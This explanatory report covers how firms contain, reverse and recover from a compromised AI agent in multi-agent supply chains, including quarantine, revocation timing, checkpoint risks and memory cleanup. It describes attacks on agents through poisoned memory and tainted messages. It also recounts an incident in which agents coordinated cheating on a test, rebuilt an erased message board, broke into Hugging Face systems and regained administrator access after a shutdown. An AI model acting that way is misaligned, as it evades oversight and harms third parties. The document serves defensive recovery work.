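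*PropGuard* tries to repair the damage instead. One model scores the agents' responses for risk, and another follows connections from the riskiest ones to map how the problem spread. The system then corrects the source and has the affected agents redo their work. On common-sense questions with randomly connected agents, this reduced the share of compromised agents from 44.7% to 18.3%, while G-Safeguard reduced it to 27.3%. The defence succeeded on 83.3% of tasks. When the researchers replaced the repair with simple disconnection, success fell to 76.7% because disconnection also removed useful information.

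Repair needs access to every affected agent's messages, memory and tool results, which the retailer has for A but not for B. A can work out a better order, but that won't recall one that has already been sent. The retailer would need to hold A's pending orders, then have A redo them without the forecast.

### Checking permission separately from judgement

A separate permission check can prevent some damage even when nobody knows which agents are tainted. Safin and colleagues built a pipeline in which a supervisor passed each task to a researcher, a validator and then an executor, which could change a database. To simulate poisoned memory, they replaced the validator with a routine that always forged an approval. Without a permission check, the executor carried out every unsafe action. Adding the check blocked all of them in three repetitions of 24 unsafe tasks, although the validator had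 approved each one.

The check combined a signed token for each task with a policy that listed which actions could affect which data. Because the attacker had the signing key, the token alone stopped no unsafe actions, while the policy alone stopped all of them. The researchers ran that comparison only once. They had also derived the policy from the same labels they used to grade the results, so its perfect score is weaker evidence. A second policy, written without those labels, did just as well, but the same team wrote it.

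This kind of check stops a tainted agent from doing something it was never allowed to do. It wouldn't stop A from ordering 4,000 cases of water, because ordering water is A's job. The retailer could add limits on content, such as requiring approval for any order more than twice the size of last year's, and use tracing to catch mistakes that stay within the limits.

### When each company has only its own logs

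*Airlock*'s coordinator reads the logs from every site. The carrier is unlikely to give the retailer such access, since its logs would also show what its other customers are shipping. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that AI providers have commercial and legal reasons to keep the origins of their systems opaque. It proposes signed statements that describe what an output depends on but leave out proprietary details. Companies would still have to agree on what to state, how precisely, and who may read it.

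*Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) addresses a similar problem among connected websites. Its system needs no central coordinator. Each service repairs its own records and passes the repair on to the services it affected, even if some of them are temporarily offline. The system recovered from four realistic attacks. On one existing web application, it added 19% to 30% to the processor load and stored 6 to 9 kilobytes per request. It works by undoing and replaying requests, which is harder with agents because a language model may respond differently the second time.

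The retailer, the carrier and the forecasting firm could use the same structure just to hold things back. The following scheme is an untested proposal:

1. Every message between firms carries a random identifier. Each firm keeps a private record of which incoming messages went into which outgoing ones.
2. A firm that finds one of its own messages suspect sends a signed notice to everyone who received it, giving the identifier and the time the problem began.
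3. Each recipient traces that identifier through its own records, holds whatever used the message, and sends notices about its own affected messages. It ignores a notice it has already handled, so notices can't circulate forever.
4. Each recipient replies with the number of items it has held, the number that have already taken effect and the number it can't trace.

The retailer would learn that B's delivery times depended on something suspect, but not how the carrier plans its routes. Since firms can issue notices only about their own messages, the retailer couldn't stop the carrier's lorries by declaring the carrier's messages suspect. This arrangement is weakest when an attacker controls the forecasting firm's systems and sends no notice. The retailer would then have to treat C's forecasts as suspect on its own evidence and warn the carrier directly, as it would for a revocation.

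A notice also has to reach each firm before that firm acts on the mistake. If each firm takes m minutes to trace a message and pass on a notice, a notice that h firms have to send in turn arrives after h × m minutes. Suppose the forecasting firm starts at 09:40 and each firm takes two minutes. The carrier hears at 09:42, one minute before the lorry leaves, and the retailer hears from the carrier at 09:44, well before the 10:00 order. If each firm takes five minutes, the carrier hears at 09:45, two minutes after the lorry leaves. The firms could measure m in a drill and routinely delay their largest orders by at least h × m minutes.

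### Signs that a quarantine is too wide or too narrow

A quarantine that is too wide keeps growing after the source has stopped, and staff release most of what they review without changing it. *Airlock* reports an example in which three coding agents revised a document together. A file store gave a reviewer an old version three times, and the system eventually marked 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted. Reading the bad text to correct it also spread the taint, so the repair kept triggering new calculations.

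Some held items also have sound evidence behind them. According to *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a study of collections of linked facts built by agents, deleting everything derived from a bad source also destroys conclusions that other evidence supports. The retailer can test the milk order by having a fresh copy of A calculate it from the shops' sales alone. If the quantity is the same, the retailer can send the order.

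When a quarantine is too narrow, errors keep appearing in places that never used the source directly. In *Keep Your Receipts*, the usual clean-up deleted only facts taken directly from the withdrawn source, and the share of contaminated queries fell only from 32.2% to 28.0%. Most of the damage was in summaries and links that agents had derived from those facts. The retailer should suspect that its quarantine is too narrow if it is holding back C's forecasts but nothing from B, or if the supplier's order book contains orders whose inputs nobody recorded.

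Asking a language model to decide which outputs to hold back is risky. *NAQD Env* (2026) tested whether three models could withdraw exactly what depended on a bad input. They withdrew at most 6% of what they should have, and only one of 3,150 attempts was completely right. Models can also withdraw too much. In examples from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* (2026), some abandoned a conclusion after losing one premise, even though it still followed from the others. The firms should instead use recorded inputs to decide what to hold back.

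A drill can reveal both errors. The forecasting firm sends a harmless test forecast, A and B use it in test orders and routes, and staff list everything it should affect. The firm then declares the forecast suspect. The quarantine is too wide if it holds anything that isn't on the list, and too narrow if it lets anything on the list through. At least one agent should reword the forecast before passing it on, because a trace that relies on matching text will probably fail at that point.

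## Decisions made before the cut-off took effect

Quarantine keeps a bad forecast from causing anything new, but by 09:53 the retailer and the carrier have already made 318 decisions with C's help. Some led to orders that a supplier is still packing, and others sent lorries that have already reached the wrong town. The firms have to settle which decisions to keep, which to reverse and who pays, all of which depends on when things happened.

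### Four moments

| Moment | Invented case | How the firms know it |
|---|---|---|
| C goes wrong | 09:00 | They work it out afterwards |
| Somebody suspects C | 09:40 | The retailer's alert log |
| The firms revoke C's permissions | 09:45 | The revocation record |
| The last gateway enforces the revocation | 09:53 | Records from the gateways and suppliers |

The retailer needs the 09:00 and 09:53 times to know where the list of doubtful decisions starts and ends. The times in between matter mainly for liability. After 09:40 the firms relied on C despite a warning, and after 09:45 C had no permission to act for them. If the retailer checked only from the revocation at 09:45, it would review the last 48 decisions and miss the other 270.

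X.509, the standard behind website certificates, lets a certificate authority record when a problem began separately from when it revoked the certificate. Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, describes two dates for an entry on a revocation list. The revocation date is when the authority processed the revocation. The optional invalidity date is the known or suspected time at which the key was compromised or the certificate became invalid for another reason. It can be earlier than the revocation date, and even earlier than lists the authority has already published. C's entry could therefore give 09:45 as the revocation date and 09:00 as the invalidity date.

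However, software may ignore the invalidity date, and the standard only requires it to check whether a certificate is valid at present. A check of C's certificate at noon may show that it is revoked without showing whether C made its 08:50 forecast before the invalidity date.

Some software also treats the revocation date as the date of the compromise. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons* therefore lets certificate authorities backdate the revocation when a key has been compromised. If they later find that the compromise began earlier, they should move the date earlier again, but may never move it later.

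An attacker who holds C's key can put any time on a message, so a forecast marked 08:50 may have been written at 09:30. The retailer should rely on the forecast's arrival time in its own log.

### Estimating when the trouble began

Until the firms know when C went wrong, the retailer should start its list from the last time it had good evidence that C was working correctly, which may be well before the first visibly bad forecast. If C last passed a test at 08:30, the provisional list runs from 08:30 to 09:53 and contains 498 decisions. If C's logs later show that the fault began at 09:00, the retailer can remove the 180 decisions made before then.

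Starting too early wastes some staff time, while starting too late lets bad orders ship before anyone looks at them. Unlike a certificate authority under Mozilla's rule, the retailer can safely move its date forward if the evidence supports it. It should record each change and the reason for it, because the date also affects how much the forecasting firm owes.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot made by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts where Drift's customers kept sales and support records. According to SC Media, the attack affected more than 700 organisations.

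*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the theft began and two days after the last known theft. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer could have reconnected it without knowing to check for stolen data. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, heard on 23 August that the attack had affected it.

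On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email product, on 9 August, to read messages in a few Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens too. The Record's *Salesloft* later reported that an intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept code, from March to June. A customer worried about Salesloft's code therefore needs to look back to March, although Cloudflare, according to The Record, dates the theft of its own data from 12 August.

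Revoking the tokens didn't recover the stolen data. The attackers had searched it for passwords and keys, some of which customers had typed into support requests. Each stolen secret might still be misused until someone replaced it, however quickly Salesloft had revoked the original tokens. Larsen and colleagues told Drift's customers to review every service connected to it, check their logs, search the exposed records for secrets, and replace any they found. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs use its services. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. Salesloft replaced customer and internal credentials while Drift was offline.

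### Four policies

| Policy | What happens to an interim decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Let stand | Nobody reopens it | The peer's past work was probably sound |
| Presume valid, but review | It goes ahead unless a reviewer finds a fault | Mistakes are rare or easy to reverse later |
| Presume invalid until confirmed | It waits, or lapses, unless somebody confirms it | Mistakes are common or hard to reverse, and waiting is cheap |
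| Void all | The firms reverse it without examining it | Nobody can tell good decisions from bad, or replacing them all is cheap |

Letting decisions stand protects people who relied on them in good faith. Browser makers took this approach in 2024 with Entrust, a certificate authority that had repeatedly broken industry rules and responded poorly when others pointed this out. There was no sign that an attacker controlled it. Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates but kept accepting any that had entered a public log by 11 November 2024, until they expired. Because the cutoff used the log's date, Entrust couldn't have avoided it by backdating certificates.

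Browser makers treated DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, very differently in 2011. An intruder had issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar found the intrusion in July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and kept quiet, but it missed the Google one. When that certificate came to light in late August, browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days. Its genuine certificates stopped working too, including many on Dutch government websites. Mozilla at first made an exception for certificates issued under the Dutch government's own authority, but soon dropped it.

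Nobody could produce a complete list of DigiNotar's false certificates, and a cutoff date wouldn't have helped because the false ones already existed. Browser makers doubted Entrust's future conduct more than its existing certificates. The retailer's case is somewhere between these two, because it has good reason to distrust C's work after 09:00 but can use its records to find and examine each decision that relied on that work.

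The two policies that involve a review differ only in how they treat decisions that staff don't check in time. Presuming these valid avoids disrupting good orders, but presuming them invalid is safer if many are bad, and somebody can still rescue a good one by confirming it. Under Mozilla's rules, for example, the holder of a certificate can authorise the original request afterwards if nobody did so at the time. After widening their assessment of the Drift theft's scope, Larsen and colleagues similarly advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

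### When a firm isn't free to void a deal

The retailer can void a decision inside its own systems whenever it likes. Once another company is involved, it may have no such right.

Under the agency-law doctrine of apparent authority, a firm that has led others to believe somebody acts for it can be bound by what that agent does, even after privately withdrawing the agent's authority. The other party's belief must be reasonable, and it stops being reasonable once that party has notice that the authority has ended. Suppose C places an order in the retailer's name at 09:46 with a supplier that has often accepted such orders and hasn't heard about the revocation. If a court treated C like a human agent, the retailer would probably have to pay. The retailer should therefore notify its suppliers as well as its gateways at 09:45.

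Many of the 318 decisions don't raise this question. When A uses C's forecast to place an order, it has the retailer's permission, so the retailer has made a bad purchase. The retailer might get out of the purchase if the supplier knew that an order for 4,000 cases was a mistake, but the supplier's software may accept the order without anyone noticing the mistake.

A dispute in Singapore shows the risk of voiding automated deals. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to trades at about 250 times the market price, and a trading firm profited through its automated program. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's highest court held that this broke its contract, which made completed trades irreversible. The court also rejected the argument that the trades were invalid because of a mistake, since the person who wrote the firm's program hadn't known that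 the other traders were mistaken.

Courts have rarely had the chance to apply these rules to AI agents, which aren't legal persons. But laws in nearly every US state already allow programs to form contracts without a person reviewing them. The safest course is to agree in advance on a period when either side can cancel an agent's order.

### Sorting the 318 decisions

Suppose 240 of the decisions are cancellable, 60 are refundable and 18 are irreversible. A cancellable order hasn't shipped yet. A refundable one has, but the supplier will take the goods back for a fee. The irreversible ones include lorry journeys that have already taken place and food that shops have sold too cheaply. (The 240 cancellable decisions aren't the same as the 240 that the firms made before the alert. The equal numbers are a coincidence.)

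The earlier estimates put the cost of a compromised C at $9,000 a minute for the retailer and $4,000 for the carrier. If a third of the six decisions a minute are bad, each bad one costs the two firms $6,500 on average. Suppose also that:

- reversing a good decision costs the two firms $1,000, because a shop runs short or a lorry leaves half empty
- each cancellation costs a supplier $100
- each return costs the two firms $800 and a supplier $400

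If the firms let every decision stand, they bear the whole loss. If they void every decision they can, they reverse good ones along with bad ones, and suppliers bear part of the cost.

| Decisions | Let stand: retailer and carrier | Let stand: suppliers | Void all: retailer and carrier | Void all: suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 cancellable | $520,000 | $0 | $160,000 | $24,000 |
| 60 refundable | $130,000 | $0 | $88,000 | $24,000 |
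| 18 irreversible | $39,000 | $0 | $39,000 | $0 |
| Total | $689,000 | $0 | $287,000 | $48,000 |

Voiding everything costs about half as much overall, but it makes suppliers who did nothing wrong bear $48,000. It also can't reduce the $39,000 loss from the irreversible decisions. If the firms refused to cover that loss, it would fall on someone else, who might sue.

Reviewing the decisions is much cheaper than either policy. If staff always judge correctly, they cancel 80 bad orders and return 20. If each check costs $10, the retailer and the carrier lose about $58,000 and the suppliers $16,000.

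There may not be enough time to check every order before it ships. Suppose the review starts at 10:00 and all 240 cancellable orders ship at noon. Three people who each need two minutes per order can check 180 by then, leaving 60 unchecked, of which 20 are bad. If the suppliers won't take these goods back, letting all 60 ship costs $130,000. Cancelling them all costs $46,000, including the suppliers' share. With these figures, presuming an order invalid is better when the chance that it is bad exceeds about 15%. If the suppliers did accept returns, the firms could let the 60 ship and send back the 20 bad ones for $24,000, so presuming validity would be cheaper.

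Staff should therefore start with the orders that are closest to their cancellation deadline and would cost the most if they were wrong. They should also review the 18 irreversible decisions, because another shop may be able to sell surplus water and a customer who received the wrong goods needs to be told.

### Who pays in the end

The table shows who bears each loss at first, but the retailer and the carrier may be able to recover some of it from the forecasting firm. A contract could divide the $689,000 by time:

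| Period | Loss if everything stands | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 to 09:40 | $520,000 | The forecasting firm, whose agent was faulty |
| 09:40 to 09:45 | $65,000 | The retailer and the carrier, which had the alert and kept using C |
| 09:45 to 09:53 | $104,000 | Whoever ran the gateways that still accepted C |

This gives each party a reason to shorten the part of the delay it controls. It also gives the forecasting firm a reason to argue that the fault began late, since each minute later would save it $13,000. So the contract should specify which logs count as evidence and who keeps them, and the forecasting firm shouldn't hold the only copy. A small AI supplier may be unable to pay half a million dollars for 40 minutes of bad forecasts, so the retailer might need insurance whatever the contract requires.

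### Reversing decisions and making them again

Around 2000, database researchers worked out how to repair records after a malicious transaction without discarding everything that followed it. The system traces the transaction's effects, much like a quarantine, but then undoes the affected transactions and reruns the legitimate ones on the corrected data.

*Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013) describes prototypes built this way. An administrator who has made a configuration mistake only has to point out the past request that caused it, rather than list the damage. When few other requests were affected, recovery took a fraction of the time of the original work. One of the prototypes, which Chandra and colleagues built for linked websites, recovered from an attack modelled on a flaw in Facebook's version of OAuth, where permission granted by one service affected others.

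The retailer can't undo a lorry's journey the way a database can restore an old value. It has to compensate by taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as returning goods or sending a second lorry. It should generally compensate in reverse order. If A ordered water, booked a loading bay for it and then hired a lorry, the retailer should cancel the lorry first, then the bay and then the order. If it cancelled the order first and the next step failed, an empty lorry could still turn up.

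Next, A has to decide again, preferably without seeing the bad forecast. In *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on code-writing agents. An attacker had added an unauthorised instruction to a message from another agent. When a check outside the model rejected the resulting program, the researchers had the model try again under different conditions.

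Their own method starts from an empty context and puts back the original task, the limits on what the program may do, a short category for the rejection, and any facts from the message that trusted records confirm. It leaves out the message itself and the rejected program. Another check outside the model then has to approve the new version. The table gives the share of attacked tasks in which the model Qwen3.5-9B, after receiving one message from another agent, produced a working program with no unauthorised effects.

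| What the model has on its second attempt | Ordinary coding tasks | Tasks that need a fact from the message |
|---|---|---|
| The bad message and the rejected program | 0.6% | Not reported |
| No message | 84.1% | 18.5% |
| The original task in a clean context | 85.4% | Not reported |
| A clean context with confirmed facts | 82.9% | 63.0% |

On ordinary tasks, keeping the bad material never produced more than 8.5% success in any of the twelve combinations of model, task set and message arrangement. Most of the improvement came from starting clean, and restoring confirmed facts helped mainly when the task depended on them. The gain from those facts varied a lot. When Mistral-7B received messages from several agents, restoring the facts raised success only from 28.5% to 30.5%.

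The models were small, and the researchers had made sure that trusted records contained the missing fact. But the retailer has no record that could confirm tomorrow's sales. A fresh copy of A would have to work from the shops' past sales instead of C's forecast. It would also need to know what has happened since the first decision. If a supplier has already delivered 4,000 cases of water and won't take them back, the correct new order is zero, even though it was 400 at 09:25.

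### Why restoring an old checkpoint is dangerous

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state that it can return to after a failure. The retailer could restore A to its 09:00 checkpoint and let it run the morning again. The checkpoint would contain no trace of C's bad forecast, but also no record of the orders A has placed since 09:00.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the missing property "execution continuity", meaning that after a restore, everything the agent relies on should fit together as it would have in one uninterrupted run. They ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored each run from a randomly chosen checkpoint, and looked for five kinds of failure.

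| Failure | How it could look at the retailer | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's state | A's memory returns to 09:00 but its files don't | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | A's notes show that an order passed its check, but the saved order is an older version | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A goes back to a supplier that the retailer has since dropped | 11.4% |
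| The second run takes a different path | A picks another supplier under an approval that staff gave for the first | 67.7% |
| An action has taken effect but the agent has lost the record | A pays the same invoice again | 2.3% |

The figures don't measure how often a restore causes real harm, since the researchers counted any mismatch that could change a task's outcome. But when they tried to exploit 30 of the failures with a malicious add-on, all 30 attacks succeeded. The 2.3% is probably too low for a retailer, because few of the test tasks had lasting effects outside the agent's own system, while A places orders and makes payments all day.

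In one full attack, staff approve an invoice and LangGraph saves a checkpoint. The agent pays, then asks an outside service for the receipt. The attacker controls that service and returns an error, so LangGraph never records the payment. After the checkpoint is restored, the invoice still appears approved but unpaid, so the agent pays it again. In another attack, the coding tool Cline goes back to a step that set up email forwarding for a test mailbox. The mail service has since switched to a real mailbox, so Cline begins forwarding real email.

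Actions can be repeated even without an attacker. *Airlock* reports that recovering from a faulty output with LangGraph's checkpoints reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. If those actions had been payments or orders, the recovery would have created new interim decisions to reverse.

Changing the order of the steps doesn't solve the problem. If A pays before recording the payment, a failure in between can make it pay twice, and if it records the payment first, the same failure can mean it never pays. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed other resources, and caused a failure between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 of them and recording first in 93. Saving more of the agent's state prevents only some failures. E2B, which saves a machine's files and memory together, avoided the first two failures in the table but still had the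 other three.

If each purchase has its own permanent number, the supplier or bank can prevent repetition by refusing to process the same number twice. The number must come from a record that a restore can't erase; otherwise A may generate a new number for the same purchase. The retailer should also remove approvals that A has already used and check the current state of every order before A continues.

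An order for "tomorrow" that A saved on Monday means something different if A resumes on Tuesday, so A should save the date instead. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in agents' saved state that depended on outside circumstances. The most common was "now", with 222 uses.

Firms can't yet expect many ready-made tools for this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It finds much more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the information's life cycle. For now, the retailer would do better to leave A's record of the morning intact and have a fresh copy of A correct the affected decisions one at a time.

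### Finding mistakes in the repair

The retailer's own records may look perfect after a bad repair, because the restore may have erased the evidence. The retailer needs to compare them with the supplier's order book and the bank's statement. Two payments under one approval suggest that A repeated an action. A delivery with no matching order suggests that A lost its record of an order. If a cancelled order comes back, some agent is probably still working from the old forecast.

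A repair can also reverse too much. The retailer can take a random sample of 30 decisions that staff cancelled and have a fresh copy of A make them again from the shops' sales records. If the copy makes the same decision in 20 of them, staff are cancelling mostly good orders, and the retailer should narrow its criteria or choose a later start date. It should also run this check on a sample of the decisions it kept, because any bad decisions missed by starting too late will be among them.

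## Cleaning shared memory and readmitting a system

By the afternoon the retailer has corrected its orders, but traces of C's 09:20 forecast may remain in the memory the retailer's agents share. Suppose A saved three things that morning: the forecast of 4,000 cases, a summary with the claim that demand for bottled water had risen tenfold, and a rule to book an extra lorry whenever demand rises that much. Another agent could read any of them next week, when nobody is thinking about C. The retailer has to deal with all three and decide separately whether to readmit C.

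### Revoked records that still guide decisions

Many memory systems keep a record after new information contradicts it and mark it as revoked, so that staff can later see what the agents knew at the time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* tested whether the mark stops agents from acting on the record, using five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) and nine scenarios. Each scenario paired a revoked record that permitted something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, with a current policy that prohibited it. Nine language models each answered an ordinary question ten times, using whatever the memory returned.

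Two set-ups, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its usual filter switched off, returned the revoked record with a mark that an application could have used. Both ranked the revoked record above its replacement in every scenario. The researchers attribute this to the old policies' more absolute wording, which similarity search tends to rank higher. Without a defence, the models chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials.

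| Defence | Trials with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check that blocks actions in conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes revoked records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction did little because nothing in the text showed which of the two policies was out of date. The check on actions had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the revoked policies to compare against. More capable models weren't consistently safer. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, and both the highest and lowest rates came from the group of smaller, cheaper models. With mem0, changing a single setting made the difference between no unsafe actions and 341 in 810 trials.

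A filter can only exclude entries that have been marked. When the researchers supplied the policies as ordinary text and explained the change only in prose, mem0, langmem and cognee kept both policies and marked neither in all nine scenarios. Graphiti marked the old policy in four of the nine. So someone has to mark C's forecast itself as revoked, then confirm that an ordinary search no longer returns it. It isn't enough for the retailer to add a note to the memory that the forecast was wrong.

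The revoked records in this study were mostly an organisation's own superseded policies, so applying the results to a revoked peer's outputs is an inference. A might give less weight to another firm's forecast than to its own employer's policy. But each revoked policy had a replacement that contradicted it, whereas C's forecast may be the only figure for water that A can find.

### Origin checks and second opinions

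Some defences against poisoned memory sign each record when an agent writes it and later reject any record without a valid signature. They can catch text an outsider has inserted, but a revoked policy still passes because the organisation wrote it, and C's forecast would pass because C signed it. The signature shows where a record came from, but the agent also needs to know whether the record is still valid when reading it.

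If the retailer blocked everything C signed after 09:00, the summary and the lorry rule would remain, because A wrote those. The researchers tested a similar case on Graphiti. After an agent had acted on a revoked policy, they stored its decision as a new record and gave related tasks to three further agents in turn. The filter removed the old policy but left the decision, which was unmarked. The first agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs and the third in 83.1%.

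Those rates apply to applications that deliberately record what their agents decide, as a retailer might do for its auditors. When the researchers instead passed the 358 decisions through Graphiti's normal process for taking in text, it kept only 43, and the first agent's rate was 7.5%.

Asking a second agent to review the decision hardly helped. The reviewer was asked separately what the policy required and didn't see the first agent's proposal. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too. Both had searched the same memory and retrieved the revoked record. When the first agent didn't save its decision, the reviewer agreed with it less often, but still in 81.7% of such runs. Filtering every agent's searches reduced unsafe actions to zero. If the retailer wants an independent check on A's water order, the reviewer should work from the shops'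 sales records, not A's memory.

### Finding everything built on a bad record

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a way to clean up derived material as well as its source:

1. Follow the provenance records from the bad item and withdraw everything that agents derived from it, including summaries, saved results and procedures.
2. Rebuild what is worth rebuilding from unaffected material and, if there is one, a corrected source.
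3. Put a replacement into service only if it passes its tests and everything it depends on has passed too.

Six existing memory systems, which don't trace derived material in this way, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. The new method leaves none when provenance records are complete, but that follows from its design. Much of the withdrawn material never returns, however. On a benchmark of tasks that use software tools, the method restored 22.4% of the items it classed as repairable when the source was gone, and 45.1% when a corrected source was available. The retailer should therefore replace the forecast with the actual sales figures as soon as it has them.

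The tests in the third step need to check both format and task performance. A format check alone wrongly passed 88.6% of stale replacements and a task performance check alone passed 29.8%, while the two together passed none.

Deleting the bad records may not correct the answer either. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had to name a button on a web page. Its memory stored the same mistake three times, as raw evidence, as an observation and as a short answer, much like A's three records. Several methods deleted all three, but the agent still gave a wrong answer, in some cases because useful context had also been deleted. The methods that succeeded also replayed the agent's earlier work.

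All of this depends on finding the derived items. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the provenance links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, because a missing link hides everything beyond it. Suppose an item connects to the source through k links in a row, and each link is missing with probability q. A trace then fails to reach the item with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With k = 19, the formula gives 17.4% when q is 1% and 62.3% when q is 5%. The researchers measured 17.7% and 61.8%. Real memories branch, so 19 isn't the length of an actual chain, but the formula still shows how quickly small gaps in the records add up.

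A clean-up therefore covers only the derived material that somebody has found. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes between blocking a harmful action, repairing the record behind it, and repairing everything derived from that record. It found little evidence on the last of these. A clean-up has to close every route, because an attacker needs only one. In *SkillJack* (2026), agents derived skills from planted records, and those skills led them to break policy on 10 of 25 tasks. After the researchers deleted the records, the skills still led agents to break policy on 8 of 25.

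If the retailer has also trained a model on the morning's records, cleaning the memory won't remove what the model learned. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, cleaning the memory raised the share of material a trained add-on suppressed, out of everything it should have forgotten, from 8.7% to 12.5%. Adding a round of unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget, raised it to 86.4%.

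The retailer can check whether anything remains in the shared memory by giving the same water-ordering task to two fresh copies of A, one with the memory and one without. If the copy with the memory orders far more, something probably remains. The retailer should repeat the test a week later, because agents may have written new summaries from an item that the first search missed.

### A halt and a wipe that left the cause in place

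Even a perfect clean-up doesn't explain why C went wrong. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which new agents rebuilt a message board the company had just erased, shows what can happen when a system restarts before anyone knows the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first messages to May. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled the repository that held the board, OpenAI took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the second board appeared by the next day. Over the following days, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

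According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that rebuilt the message board ran a research model that the company had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during training and that the training had rewarded some of it, which may have contributed. The tasks also contributed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Starting new agents did not change the model's habits or the unsolved tasks.

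The staff leading the response on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were, although another team had noticed some in late May. They repaired the repository, which was a reasonable response to the problem they could see.

OpenAI's second response went further. After an alert on 19 July, it stopped the tests, locked away the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and halted training and use of the model and others derived from it. OpenAI still had trouble finding everything. Staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, but they found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Agents running a different model also found material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used it to regain administrator access.

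This incident shows that replacing an instance may leave the cause in place. One incident can't show how often a restart fails, though, and the explanation comes largely from the company's own investigation. DynaTrust, the trust-score system that swaps a distrusted agent for a copy without its memory, would remove a fault in the memory but not one in the model.

### What C's owner has to show

Before the retailer restores any permissions, the forecasting firm should provide four kinds of evidence.

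| What the firm has to show | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It has found the cause | An explanation that fits the 09:00 start, and a test copy in which the firm can switch the fault on and off | There may be a second cause |
| C runs the approved software | A fresh attestation of the model, tools and standing instructions | The approved version may contain the fault |
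| Only C can use its keys | New keys from a clean machine, and gateways that refuse new requests signed with the old ones | The attacker may still be inside the firm's systems |
| C works properly | A limited trial on questions with known answers | C may behave well only during the trial |

The cause matters most because C could satisfy the other three conditions and still fail again. If the cause was bad data from D, for example, new keys and a fresh attestation would not stop C from failing again.

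The retailer may want to go back to the version of C that worked at 08:50. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that staff test this recovery procedure beforehand. The old version may need older tools or a different memory format, so the retailer should save those details with it. Ding and colleagues warn that a restored agent can also regain revoked permissions. The retailer should give C a new delegation and make sure its gateways still refuse the old one.

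The length of the trial depends on how subtle the fault might be. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that the repair failed, that a faulty C gets a third of its answers wrong, and that a healthy C gets every test question right. After n correct answers in a row, the odds that C is still faulty are (2/3)ⁿ to 1. Under the rule that justified holding C's orders for approval, staff can stop reviewing them once the probability of a fault falls below about 0.6%, which takes 13 correct answers.

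If a faulty C is wrong only once in 100 answers, it would cost the retailer about $270 a minute instead of $9,000. The retailer can then accept a probability of up to about 16% that C is still faulty, but it still takes 168 correct answers to get the probability that low. Another reason to insist on knowing the cause of the fault is that an attacker who can tell the trial from real work can make C answer every trial question correctly, and then the trial proves nothing, however long it is.

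### Returning permissions in steps

OpenAI brought its research work back in stages. It cleared workloads separately, each under its own restrictions, and in August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested smaller ones. It was also writing clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart. The retailer could use a similar sequence for C:

| Step | What C may do | When to move on |
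|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer test questions | It passes a trial of the agreed length |
| 2 | Make real forecasts that no agent reads | The forecasts match actual sales for a week or two |
| 3 | Send forecasts to A, while staff approve each order | Staff rarely need to change an order because of C |
| 4 | Support small orders without approval | A month passes without a fault that the firm can't explain |
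| 5 | Support orders of any size | This restores C's former role |
| 6 | Delegate to D and other agents | Only if the retailer still needs this |

The second step catches errors that the test questions miss, but it takes time because the retailer has to wait for the sales. Delegation comes last because, if the fault returned after that, the firm would have to find and revoke other agents too. At each step, C's credentials should be short-lived, so its permissions lapse unless somebody chooses to renew them. An unexplained fault should send C back to the first step, since it suggests the firm didn't find the real cause.

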